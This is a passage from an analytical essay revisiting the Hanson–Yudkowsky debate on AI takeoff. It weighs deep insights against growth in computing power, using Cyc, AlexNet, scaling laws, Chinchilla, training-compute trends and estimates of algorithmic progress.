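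Cyc's failure weakens Hanson's argument for a reason besides the hand entry of its knowledge. Hanson had concluded from Lenat's work that architecture is overrated. But Cyc had a great deal of content for its time, and that content went unused because the system had no powerful procedure for learning from it. Yudkowsky needed to show only that some architectures make use of knowledge and others do not, and Cyc is a good example of one that did not.

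### What Hanson has said since

Hanson continued to apply the evidence about innovation to AI after neural networks had taken over the field. In September 2019 he discussed it with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. He thought that AI progress was not very "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in big chunks (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, AI Impacts, 2019).

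His best measure was citations, the number of times other papers refer to a paper. He said the distribution looks much the same in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers accounting for a relatively small share of all citations. He also mentioned a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement.

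Neither measure is strong evidence about AI. Citation counts measure how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a system, and people stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted. The locomotive record does measure performance, but only for a machine with one narrow job.

In the same interview, Hanson readily called AlphaGo a lump. The program, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. He thought it stood out if one expected all teams to progress smoothly and equally, but not when compared with the uneven progress of the previous seventy years of computing. Experienced researchers, he said, could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real tasks. He compared the AI boom of the time to earlier ones, from the 1930s to the 1990s, and thought that human-level AI was probably at least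 a century away. The comparison now looks weaker, because the boom has kept growing for the seven years since.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw examples of big innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. The transformer, which many people would now offer as such an example, was already two years old at the time.

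He still believed that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He argued that academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, but that living things and industry improve through many details, and he expected minds to be like living things. Insects can do many small things robustly in messy surroundings, and he thought engineers could not yet match them even with enough hardware.

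Language models are the most direct challenge to this part of his view, since one training procedure now produces a single network that translates, writes code and answers questions about law. Hanson could reply that the network acquired thousands of specialised tools in training, and that these tools are content. He would then still be defending the importance of content, but he would be giving up the expectation that people would have to build the tools one at a time.

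Some of his other writing applied the same outlook to economics and safety. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) noted that Marx and Engels had wrongly predicted that a few giant firms would take over every industry, and he used the variety of real firms as a reason to expect many separate AI systems. This analogy is more about who will own AI than about what makes it capable. In *Foom Update*, Hanson (2022) argued that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a tool before thinking about how to control it, which is reasonable if progress comes in small steps but dangerous if it does not. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to a later post, quotes him as still attributing steady economic growth to innovations being "typically tiny compared to the world economy".

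In the 2019 interview, Hanson presented his view as the most reasonable default and AlphaGo as compatible with it. That is a more modest claim than having predicted the success of neural networks, which others who have revisited the debate say he did. They usually say that he was right about computing power and Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Their best evidence is the last of Hanson's five reasons, that success comes when falling costs let people "implement old methods more vigorously". He published it in July 2011, a year before a neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest and started the present run of successes.

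## How to tell a deep insight from an ordinary improvement

Whether AI's successes since 2012 came from a few deep insights depends on what counts as deep. Yudkowsky never said how wide a range of problems an insight must make easier, and Hanson gave no scale for telling wide insights from narrow ones. As a result, people who know the record well disagree about how many deep insights there were and which of the two men was right.

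### Two ways to count the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, compared each prediction in the debate with what later happened and asked whose followers would have been more surprised. On whether progress comes from a handful of big insights or many small ones, it concluded that the world "looks a great deal more like Hanson's view". Its evidence was an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the improvement from the company's language model GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) to the podcaster Lex Fridman as a hundred little things rather than a few big ones.

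A commenter under the essay disagreed. As far as they could tell, GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with a lot more compute, plus a lot of engineering that let the training run on more chips but did little to improve the model. They were willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code that differed from GPT-3 by "0 to 2 concrete insights". They reasoned that the first system to reach a new level is often full of hacks because its builders do not yet understand the problem, and that later versions drop the hacks.

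Altman and the commenter could both be right, because they were counting different things. Suppose a team makes a hundred changes to a training method, and each improves its efficiency by 2%. The total gain is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about sevenfold. A year later, somebody discovers that all hundred changes were making up for one badly chosen setting, and that correcting it gives the same gain. The team did a hundred pieces of work, but people who understand the method would count one idea.

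The two counts bear on different parts of the original dispute. The first project to succeed has to do all the work, which hurts the chances of a project in a basement. Later rivals need only the ideas that survived, so a short list helps them catch up. If the commenter was right, methods are as compact as Yudkowsky believed, but a lead based on them is easier to lose than he thought.

Neither count for GPT-4 has much evidence behind it. OpenAI did not publish the model's design, Altman was speaking informally, and the commenter admitted that outsiders did not know how GPT-4 worked. A partial check is possible with v3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits three techniques with making v3 the best open model of its time on a tenth of the compute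 used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. The first compresses the model's working record of earlier text, the second is a set of changes to an older way of running only part of the network for each token, and the third trains the model to predict several tokens ahead.

Three is much closer to the commenter's number than to Altman's. But Epoch AI was comparing v3 with Llama 3, so its list leaves out whatever changed between GPT-3 and Llama 3. It also covers only the design of the network, and so omits better data, which Epoch AI credits with part of the yearly fall in training costs. Since one of the three items is itself a set of changes, the total also depends on what counts as one idea.

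### Seven tests

An idea can look deep by one standard and ordinary by another, so it helps to keep the standards apart.

The most obvious sign is the size of the gain at a stated level of compute. Researchers often express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Judging that number requires knowing how fast ordinary progress is. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists three estimates of how fast language model training becomes more efficient, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. An idea that brought a threefold gain would therefore be worth about a year of the field's normal progress.

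METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Doubling the speed takes about seventy such improvements (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2), which would cost about $175,000 at a constant price. The price would probably rise as the easy improvements ran out, but a developer might still be able to buy a doubling without any deep insight, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of one.

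The size of a gain can also mislead because it depends on the test conditions. A method that does nothing in a small training run may help a lot in a large one, and almost any method looks good next to a badly tuned baseline.

Breadth, the number of different kinds of task an idea improves, is the test closest to Yudkowsky's definition. The essayist pointed out that a real improvement to the transformer would help with speech, text and images, but that is partly because so many systems now share one design. A bug fix in software that every laboratory uses would help just as widely without being an insight.

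Researchers can also remove an idea from a finished system and measure how much performance drops (ablation). This is the most direct of the seven tests, but it gives misleading results when ideas interact. The table shows the training efficiency of two hypothetical systems, each using two ideas.

| | Neither idea | Only one of the two | Both ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 4 |

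In system A, the two ideas do nearly the same job. Removing either one lowers efficiency by only 9%, so both look trivial, although together they more than doubled it. In system B, neither idea works alone, so removing either one eliminates the whole gain and each seems responsible for all of it.

Nobody can rerun history with one cause removed, though people try to imagine it. Another commenter under the essay compared sending modern chips back to 2008 without the later ideas to sending back the 2017 transformer paper without the chips, and guessed that the paper would have helped more. But the commenter also assumed that people in 2008 would build more and faster hardware once they knew what to run on it. The second scenario adds computing power as well as the idea, so the thought experiment does not separate the two causes.

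Comparing a result with earlier work helps to distinguish a new idea from an old one run on a faster machine. But almost every idea has precursors. Mathematicians had been calculating areas and tangents for centuries before Newton, so by a strict standard even calculus was a rearrangement of earlier work.

Calculus, Yudkowsky's own example of an insight, also fails the test of whether somebody else was about to find the idea. Leibniz worked it out independently within about ten years of Newton and published first. This doesn't make calculus shallow, because the test measures how long a lead an idea could give the person who has it. That lead matters a great deal for the question of a local takeoff. The test is hard to apply to companies that keep their research secret, since outsiders don't know how close those companies were to finding the idea.

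Another test is whether people saw an idea's importance before it had proved itself. In a reply to the commenter who expected 0 to 2 insights, the essayist suggested that Yudkowsky's view implies that people can tell a deep insight from a clever hack in advance, and doubted that they usually can. A team that cannot tell which of its ideas is the important one does not know which to keep secret.

Confidence in an idea before it has been tested is evidence of insight only if one also counts the confident failures. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel recalls Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute announced in 2001 as a tool for building AI. The announcement promised concepts that nobody had seen before and solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Little work followed. Yudkowsky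 has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He can reasonably ask for that, but Flare is still one of the failures to count.

The last test is how briefly the idea can be described. Neural networks do very well on it, since a few dozen lines of code can express the central part of a language model. However, those lines depend on large libraries of other people's software, and they leave out the parameters, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. Another problem is that the test ranks "use more compute" above any architecture, because it is shorter to describe.

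### Why the tests have to come before the record

With seven tests available, it is easy to reach whatever verdict one likes. Suppose that each test was equally likely to favour either man, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them favoured Hanson would be

1 − (1/2)⁷ = 127/128

or about 99%, and the chance for Yudkowsky would be the same. Real tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but anybody who chooses a test after seeing the record can usually find one that gives the desired answer.

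Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that we could have predicted an outcome once we know it, makes this worse. A successful idea soon seems obvious, so a reader today may dismiss it as a small step that anybody would have taken. A participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post said that the early arguments for AI risk are now so familiar that people underrate how hard they were to invent. Hindsight can also make a successful idea look deeper than it was, because we forget the many failed ideas that once looked just as promising.

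The essayist's method of asking how surprised each man's followers would have been has the same problem, because someone who already knows the outcome has to imagine the surprise of someone who doesn't. Vague predictions make this harder. A later reviewer of the essay distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that readers will later take for correct predictions. The reviewer wrote that if people still argue about the result when the time is up, the prediction may have been astrology all along.

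A careful scorer would therefore decide beforehand how large a gain has to be, at what level of compute and in how many fields, and then list every idea that qualifies, including the forgotten ones. The size and breadth of the gain are the natural tests of depth, since a deep insight is supposed to bring a large gain across many tasks. The tests of rival discovery and foresight are better for judging whether an insight could give one group a lasting lead. One reader of the essay opened a prediction market, where people bet on future events, on whether a simple architecture would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency before 2026. The market set a target and a date in advance, but someone still had to judge whether an architecture counted as simple.

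### Few insights and a simple design

The claim that AI needs only a few insights is different from the claim that the finished system will be simple, though people often treat them as the same. The essayist gave the example of a rocket, which takes few ideas to steer but is still a very complicated machine. The reverse is also possible, since a simple design may come out of thousands of failed experiments.

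The difference matters because Yudkowsky later claimed credit for predicting simplicity. In the discussions of late 2021, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can design cars. The essayist searched the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", did not find the argument, and titled that section of the essay "Claim probably not made". Yudkowsky did write that a machine able to do research in biology would need a mind that could learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about breadth, and a very complicated machine could fulfil it.

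Hanson had taken a clearer position. In an old remark, he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. People still argue about whether language models have reached the human level, but this approach has brought them much closer to it than his remark implied it could. The success of simple designs is therefore stronger evidence against Hanson than it is for Yudkowsky's count of insights.

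In the exchange over GPT-4, the essayist eventually split the question into parts, and thought that the spread of the work over many people and places favoured Hanson and that the elegance of the final architecture favoured Yudkowsky, though "elegant" was hard to define. Whether progress was incremental was probably too ambiguous to score.

### Opposite verdicts on one record

Yudkowsky has said that later events supported his views better than Hanson's. Garfinkel disagreed, in a post mainly about how far people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI. Yudkowsky had forecast (p. 436) that a small team's "new deep insights", together with published work, would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel thought that the arguments for this were weak and that Hanson's emphasis on compute and content fitted the following decade better.

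Garfinkel's verdict relies on the size of the gain at a low level of compute. He has a strong case by that test, since no small team with a small computer has come near what Yudkowsky described. But this doesn't show how many ideas a team with plenty of compute would need. Garfinkel also called his own examples cherry-picked, and explained in later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he had used the first ones that came to mind. He considered this one among the more disputable.

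Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that he was amazed anybody could see the past decade as a strong vindication of Hanson, who he said had favoured small separate models that experts built for each problem. He pointed to simple, general architectures that fit into a few dozen lines of code, solve problems in many fields and reduce whole subfields to minor variants. He was relying on short description and breadth, and his case is good on both. But he included vastly more compute in Yudkowsky's picture, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2008 guess that a desktop computer might be enough. He also noted that rivals had followed some advances quickly because the algorithms were so simple, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

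Garfinkel agreed in his answer that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on having many separate modules. He defended only the broad view that compute and data are central. By then he and Gwern barely contradicted each other, since Gwern was judging the form of the systems and Garfinkel was judging what it took to make them work.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, divided the credit along the same line in a comment on the 2023 essay. He thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on very general architectures and on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and Hanson had one on the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. He was willing to postpone judgment on most other questions. His point about architectures concerns how general they are, and his points for Hanson concern resources and markets, so he did not judge how many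 insights AI progress had taken.

Secondhand reports of such verdicts need checking. In the thread under Garfinkel's post, one participant wrote that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions had looked particularly bad, but later corrected this. Christiano in fact thought Hanson had come out ahead on whether progress would be sudden and whether rivals would keep up.

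## What more computing power contributed

Hanson's 2011 remark about applying old methods "more vigorously" contains two claims, that the methods are old and that falling hardware prices put them to use. The first has held up better.

### AlexNet

AI's current run of successes began in September 2012 at the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 kinds. AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

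Most of AlexNet's parts were old. Backpropagation, which works the corrections to the parameters back through the layers, had been popular since 1986. The first five layers were convolutional, so each one slid the same small pattern detectors over every part of the image, and a detector for an edge or an ear worked wherever one appeared. Yann LeCun had used such layers to read handwritten digits by 1989. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, had already trained convolutional networks on graphics chips in 2011 to recognise digits and traffic signs.

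*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, 2012) described one part of its method as new, a technique against overfitting called dropout. Overfitting is the tendency of a large network to memorise its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in the largest layers at each training step, so the network cannot come to depend on any particular combination of them. The paper's network, AlexNet, needed some protection against overfitting because it had 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training photographs.

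A graphics processor (GPU) contains many simple units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video games, but they also suit neural networks, whose layers consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in five to six days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. The processor of a good desktop computer in 2008 could do at most about 10¹¹ a second, so it would have needed 54 days at full speed, and much longer in practice. A researcher could wait that long for one run, but designing a network involves training dozens that don't work.

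AlexNet is therefore a good example of what Hanson described. Gamers had paid for the hardware, and most of the method was more than twenty years old. But more computation alone was not enough. Two months earlier, Google had trained a network on unlabelled images with slightly more compute than AlexNet used (6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate), and people remember that network mainly because one of its units responded to cats.

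AlexNet also counts against the other half of Hanson's reason, that recent successes had combined many small contributions. It learned its own visual features by one general procedure. The programs it beat were closer to Hanson's description, since their builders had designed features by hand and then combined them.

### Scaling laws

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he observed that AI researchers had tried since the 1950s to build their own knowledge into their systems, but that simple algorithms able to use more compute had more often produced the breakthroughs. The rule supports Hanson's view on resources but goes against the hopes he had for Cyc.

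In the following year, researchers began to state the relationship as a formula. A scaling law describes how the loss of one kind of model, trained in one way, changes with the compute that goes into it:

loss = floor + k × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, k is a constant that depends on the method, and the exponent a sets how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks as compute grows. The avoidable loss is the part above the floor, which remains however much compute a developer uses because nobody can predict text perfectly. Measurements from 2022 imply a floor of about 1.7 and an exponent of roughly 0.15 for transformers. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, a reduction of about 29%. The table starts from a model with a loss of 1.94 and a floor of 1.69, which leaves an avoidable loss of 0.25. The last column converts the loss into the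 typical probability the model gives the correct next token.

| Compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.87 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.82 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each row takes ten times as much computing power as the one above and brings a smaller gain. These gains may still justify the expense, because loss does not directly measure ability. In his 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern argued that a model first learns an enormous number of facts, because facts often help it predict the next word. It learns reasoning late, when the loss is already falling slowly, because reasoning helps only now and then. If he is right, a small fall in loss at a late stage can bring the abilities that people most want. The formula cannot show whether he is right, because it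 has no term for what a model can do.

Yudkowsky had expected diminishing returns too. In a post of 2 December 2008 (p. 263 of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky), he supposed that a moderately sophisticated AI might improve only ten times faster if it had ten thousand times more computing power. That is a power law with an exponent of 0.25, though for a different quantity. He thought hardware mattered a good deal to a program that already worked, but he misjudged how much hardware a program would need to work at all.

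### The Kaplan recipe and the Chinchilla correction

A developer with a bigger compute budget has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first influential answer in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and concluded that most of any increase should go into size:

parameters ∝ C^0.73, tokens ∝ C^0.27

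Under this recipe, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported a different answer from Kaplan's team, based on more than 400 training runs. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion, so ten times more compute means about 3.2 times more of each, and that the best ratio was around twenty tokens per parameter. They traced part of the earlier error to the schedule for shrinking the updates to the model during training. Kaplan's team had not adjusted this schedule to the length of each run, which made extra text look less useful than it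 was.

DeepMind tested the new recipe on a model called Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, even though Epoch AI puts its training compute slightly lower, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher.

For two years, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world had divided their compute badly between model size and training text. The correction was easy to apply, and it was a better method rather than more compute, though only people with a great deal of compute could have found it. It also made text scarcer, because a developer who follows it needs far more training text for a model of a given size.

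### How fast training compute has grown

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models. The last two columns show how long the same arithmetic would have taken on a desktop computer at 10¹¹ operations a second and on the fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, at about 10¹⁵. The times are for machines running at perfect efficiency, which no real machine reaches.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | 2008 desktop | Fastest computer of 2008 |
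|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 54 days | 8 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 years | 2 hours |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6 years | 5 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 600 years | 22 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 98,000 years | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 million years | 670 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160 million years | 16,000 years |

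OpenAI increased its training compute about 17,000-fold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3 while keeping the same basic design. This is the clearest case of progress from giving an old method more compute, though the method was only a few years old. Gwern recalled that many researchers dismissed GPT-3 at the time as a colossal waste that had produced moderate gains on benchmarks, and that two years later they dismissed the same gains as obvious.

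Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The trend for the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold in that time. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% confidence range of four- to sixfold growth a year and still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

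The growth in training compute gives less support to Hanson's claim about prices. Epoch AI found that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys only about 1.4 times more compute than it did a year earlier (5 ÷ 3.5). This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that computing power per dollar has risen 49% a year among AI chips sold since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in compute. Cheap gaming cards made AlexNet possible, but the larger models exist mainly because companies became willing to spend far more.

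Every team can buy faster chips, as Hanson had noted, but few have the budgets for large amounts of computing power, so spending matters for who gets ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The figure covers running its models as well as training them.

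Many estimates of the compute used to train individual models are rough, because the largest developers have mostly stopped publishing the figures. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates the estimate as low in precision. For some other models, including GPT-4.5, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tests this method on models whose compute it knows, the results are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates made this way cannot be evidence that compute raises benchmark scores, because they were derived from those scores.

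GPT-5 (2025) is a partial exception to the trend. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, but that it performed better because OpenAI had found new techniques for the later stages of training. Epoch AI thought those techniques were probably not yet mature enough to use at GPT-4.5's scale, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs.

### A human-level mind on a desktop

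In a comment under one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected one could build a mind about as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 257). He was discussing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had forecast the hardware almost exactly but had overestimated how much computing power a mind needs.

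He reasoned that natural selection had not designed the brain very cleverly. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so a brain that must react within a second can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. He thought that much of the brain's parallel machinery exists to make up for this slowness, and that a computer could do without that machinery because its processor takes billions of steps a second. He called the estimate rough, with "no real numbers behind it".

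Training GPT-4, which falls short of a person in many ways, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A desktop computer from 2008, running at 10¹¹ operations a second, would need about 6.7 million years to do that much computation. If training methods became three times more efficient every year from 2023, it would take about fourteen years before that computer could train a model like GPT-4 in one year.

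This is not quite a fair test, because Yudkowsky was talking about running a mind, not training one. Running a language model takes only about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so a 2008 desktop could in principle have produced about six tokens a second, faster than most people talk. Fetching the parameters from memory would have slowed it to perhaps two or three. Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters fill four gigabytes, about the memory of a good desktop in 2008. A typical 1996 machine, with perhaps 32 megabytes, could have held less than 1% of them.

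Models of this size now run on laptops and do many things that nobody could make a supercomputer do in 2008. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the leading models within about a year. Such a card is hundreds of times faster than a 2008 desktop processor, but the finding still suggests that a given level of ability needs much less hardware to run than people assumed when they first saw that ability.

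Yudkowsky may therefore have been roughly right about how little hardware a well-designed mind needs to run, and no experiment has ruled out his larger claim. But his guess was a poor guide to who could build such a mind. The small models got their abilities from training runs that no desktop could have carried out, and many also learned from the outputs of larger models. Yudkowsky expected a machine that would need far less training, and nobody has built one with comparably broad abilities.

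### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

Yudkowsky gave the opposite reading of the same history in 2008. He wrote that computing hardware had advanced so far ahead of AI theory that people had incredibly fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking (p. 266). He expected a sudden jump once somebody found out how.

The table of training times partly supports him. Roadrunner could have trained the first transformer in about two hours and GPT-1 in an afternoon. In 2016, a year before the transformer, Google trained a translation system based on the older LSTM design with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 900 times what the first transformer took. Lack of compute clearly did not keep people from training the first transformer earlier.

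People disagree about whether sending today's chips or today's papers back to 2008 would have advanced AI more. Those who favour the papers say that a recipe for a small GPT would have been enough, because engineers could have wired existing graphics cards together or ordered special chips. With today's chips but no recipe, they think, researchers would have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because devising and programming experiments and interpreting the results takes longer than running them. On this view, researchers' time was the main limit on progress for most of the period.

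The figures suggest that researchers in 2008, given the later papers but not the later chips, could have trained models up to about GPT-2. That would have taken the world's best supercomputer three weeks, and several times longer at realistic efficiency. GPT-3 would have taken the same machine a decade, and GPT-4 would have required much more hardware. With the chips but not the papers, researchers would have had some successes almost at once. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were already well known, and one modern AI chip can do AlexNet's arithmetic in under ten minutes. Image recognition could therefore have improved sharply as soon as somebody had collected the photographs, though progress in language would have taken longer.

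People who credit computing power for AI progress ask their opponents to name an important recent success that didn't need large amounts of it, and there is no obvious answer. Gwern reached a similar view from reading old papers. Many had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the compute and data to make it work, so adjusted versions of existing designs outperformed them. He attributed the field's improvement almost entirely to hardware and to "making better use of hardware". But finding out how to use more hardware, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did, is itself research, so his explanation also gives research considerable credit.

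### How much compute it takes to discover an improvement

If new methods are the scarce ingredient, it matters whether a small team can find them. Peter Barnett, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

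Barnett's figure for the transformer is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is higher than Epoch AI's because it includes every model the team trained for the paper, including the versions with parts removed. The team's single machine, with eight graphics chips, could have done all of this computation in under six days at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the inventors of ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's training across many chips, tested it on the equivalent of about fifty of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s.

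Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under a strict limit on compute. They could have made about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and also about half with no more than eight H100 chips. The second limit still allows a lot of compute, because eight H100s running for a year can do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly enough to train GPT-3. A small company can afford them. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of better methods very much.

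The result favours Yudkowsky's small team more than any other evidence about compute, but the advantage may be temporary. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used for each new innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about a thousand H100 chips and about 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

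Barnett's totals also cover only published experiments. They leave out the computing power spent on failed ideas, on the earlier work behind each success, and on methods that companies keep secret. But Barnett points out that researchers with limited computing power would economise, so the true requirement could be lower than the published totals as well as higher. He did not measure how much each innovation improved a model, so the half of the innovations that a small team could have found may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Many of the papers report tests only on small models. A team with eight chips can find a method that works at that size, but it needs far more computing power, or a partner that has it, to learn whether the method still works in a model the size of GPT-4.

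## How much better algorithms contributed, and how this is measured

Researchers usually measure a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. Multiplying a model's actual compute by this gain gives its effective compute, so better methods and more hardware can be measured in the same unit.

A single number can describe the gain from a method that saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. With many methods the proportion changes with the size of the run, so the gain has to be a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method's result with compute C.

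### Why a gain can grow with scale

The scaling law shows how f(C) behaves. The floor of the loss depends on the text and not on the method, so only the avoidable loss matters. Let it be k₁ × C^(−a) for the old method and k₂ × C^(−b) for the new one. The new method matches the old one at C with some amount of compute N:

k₂ × N^(−b) = k₁ × C^(−a)

Solving for N gives N = (k₂/k₁)^(1/b) × C^(a/b), so the gain is

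f(C) = C / N = (k₁/k₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the new method's loss falls more steeply and its advantage grows with compute. Such a scale-dependent improvement can do worse than the old method in a small run and far better in a large one.

For example, one team measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, the main language-model design before the transformer, and 0.089 for an early type of transformer. The power of C is then 1 − 0.067/0.089, or about 0.25. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8, and six tenfold increases multiply it by about 30, with no further change to the algorithms.

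### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of progress in training methods is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results from about 200 papers on how well language models predict Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of English text, and tested 25 models themselves. Their analysis needed each model's loss, date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which they had for 231 models.

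They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year, at a steady rate. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold improvement a year.

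If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in those years, so it accounted for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues separately averaged each factor's contribution over all the ways of combining the factors, and attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

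They cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, though they hardly expected to find one, since nobody in 2014 trained language models with enormous amounts of compute. They added that the extrapolation ignores how the gains depend on scale, and that their work gives no strong reason to think a tiny model with all the modern improvements could match a huge old one.

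A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The measured rate depends heavily on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every three weeks at 88%. Anson Ho, lead author on the language-model study, gives a more extreme example in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold reduction each month would be a reduction of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

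### When laboratories choose their own compute

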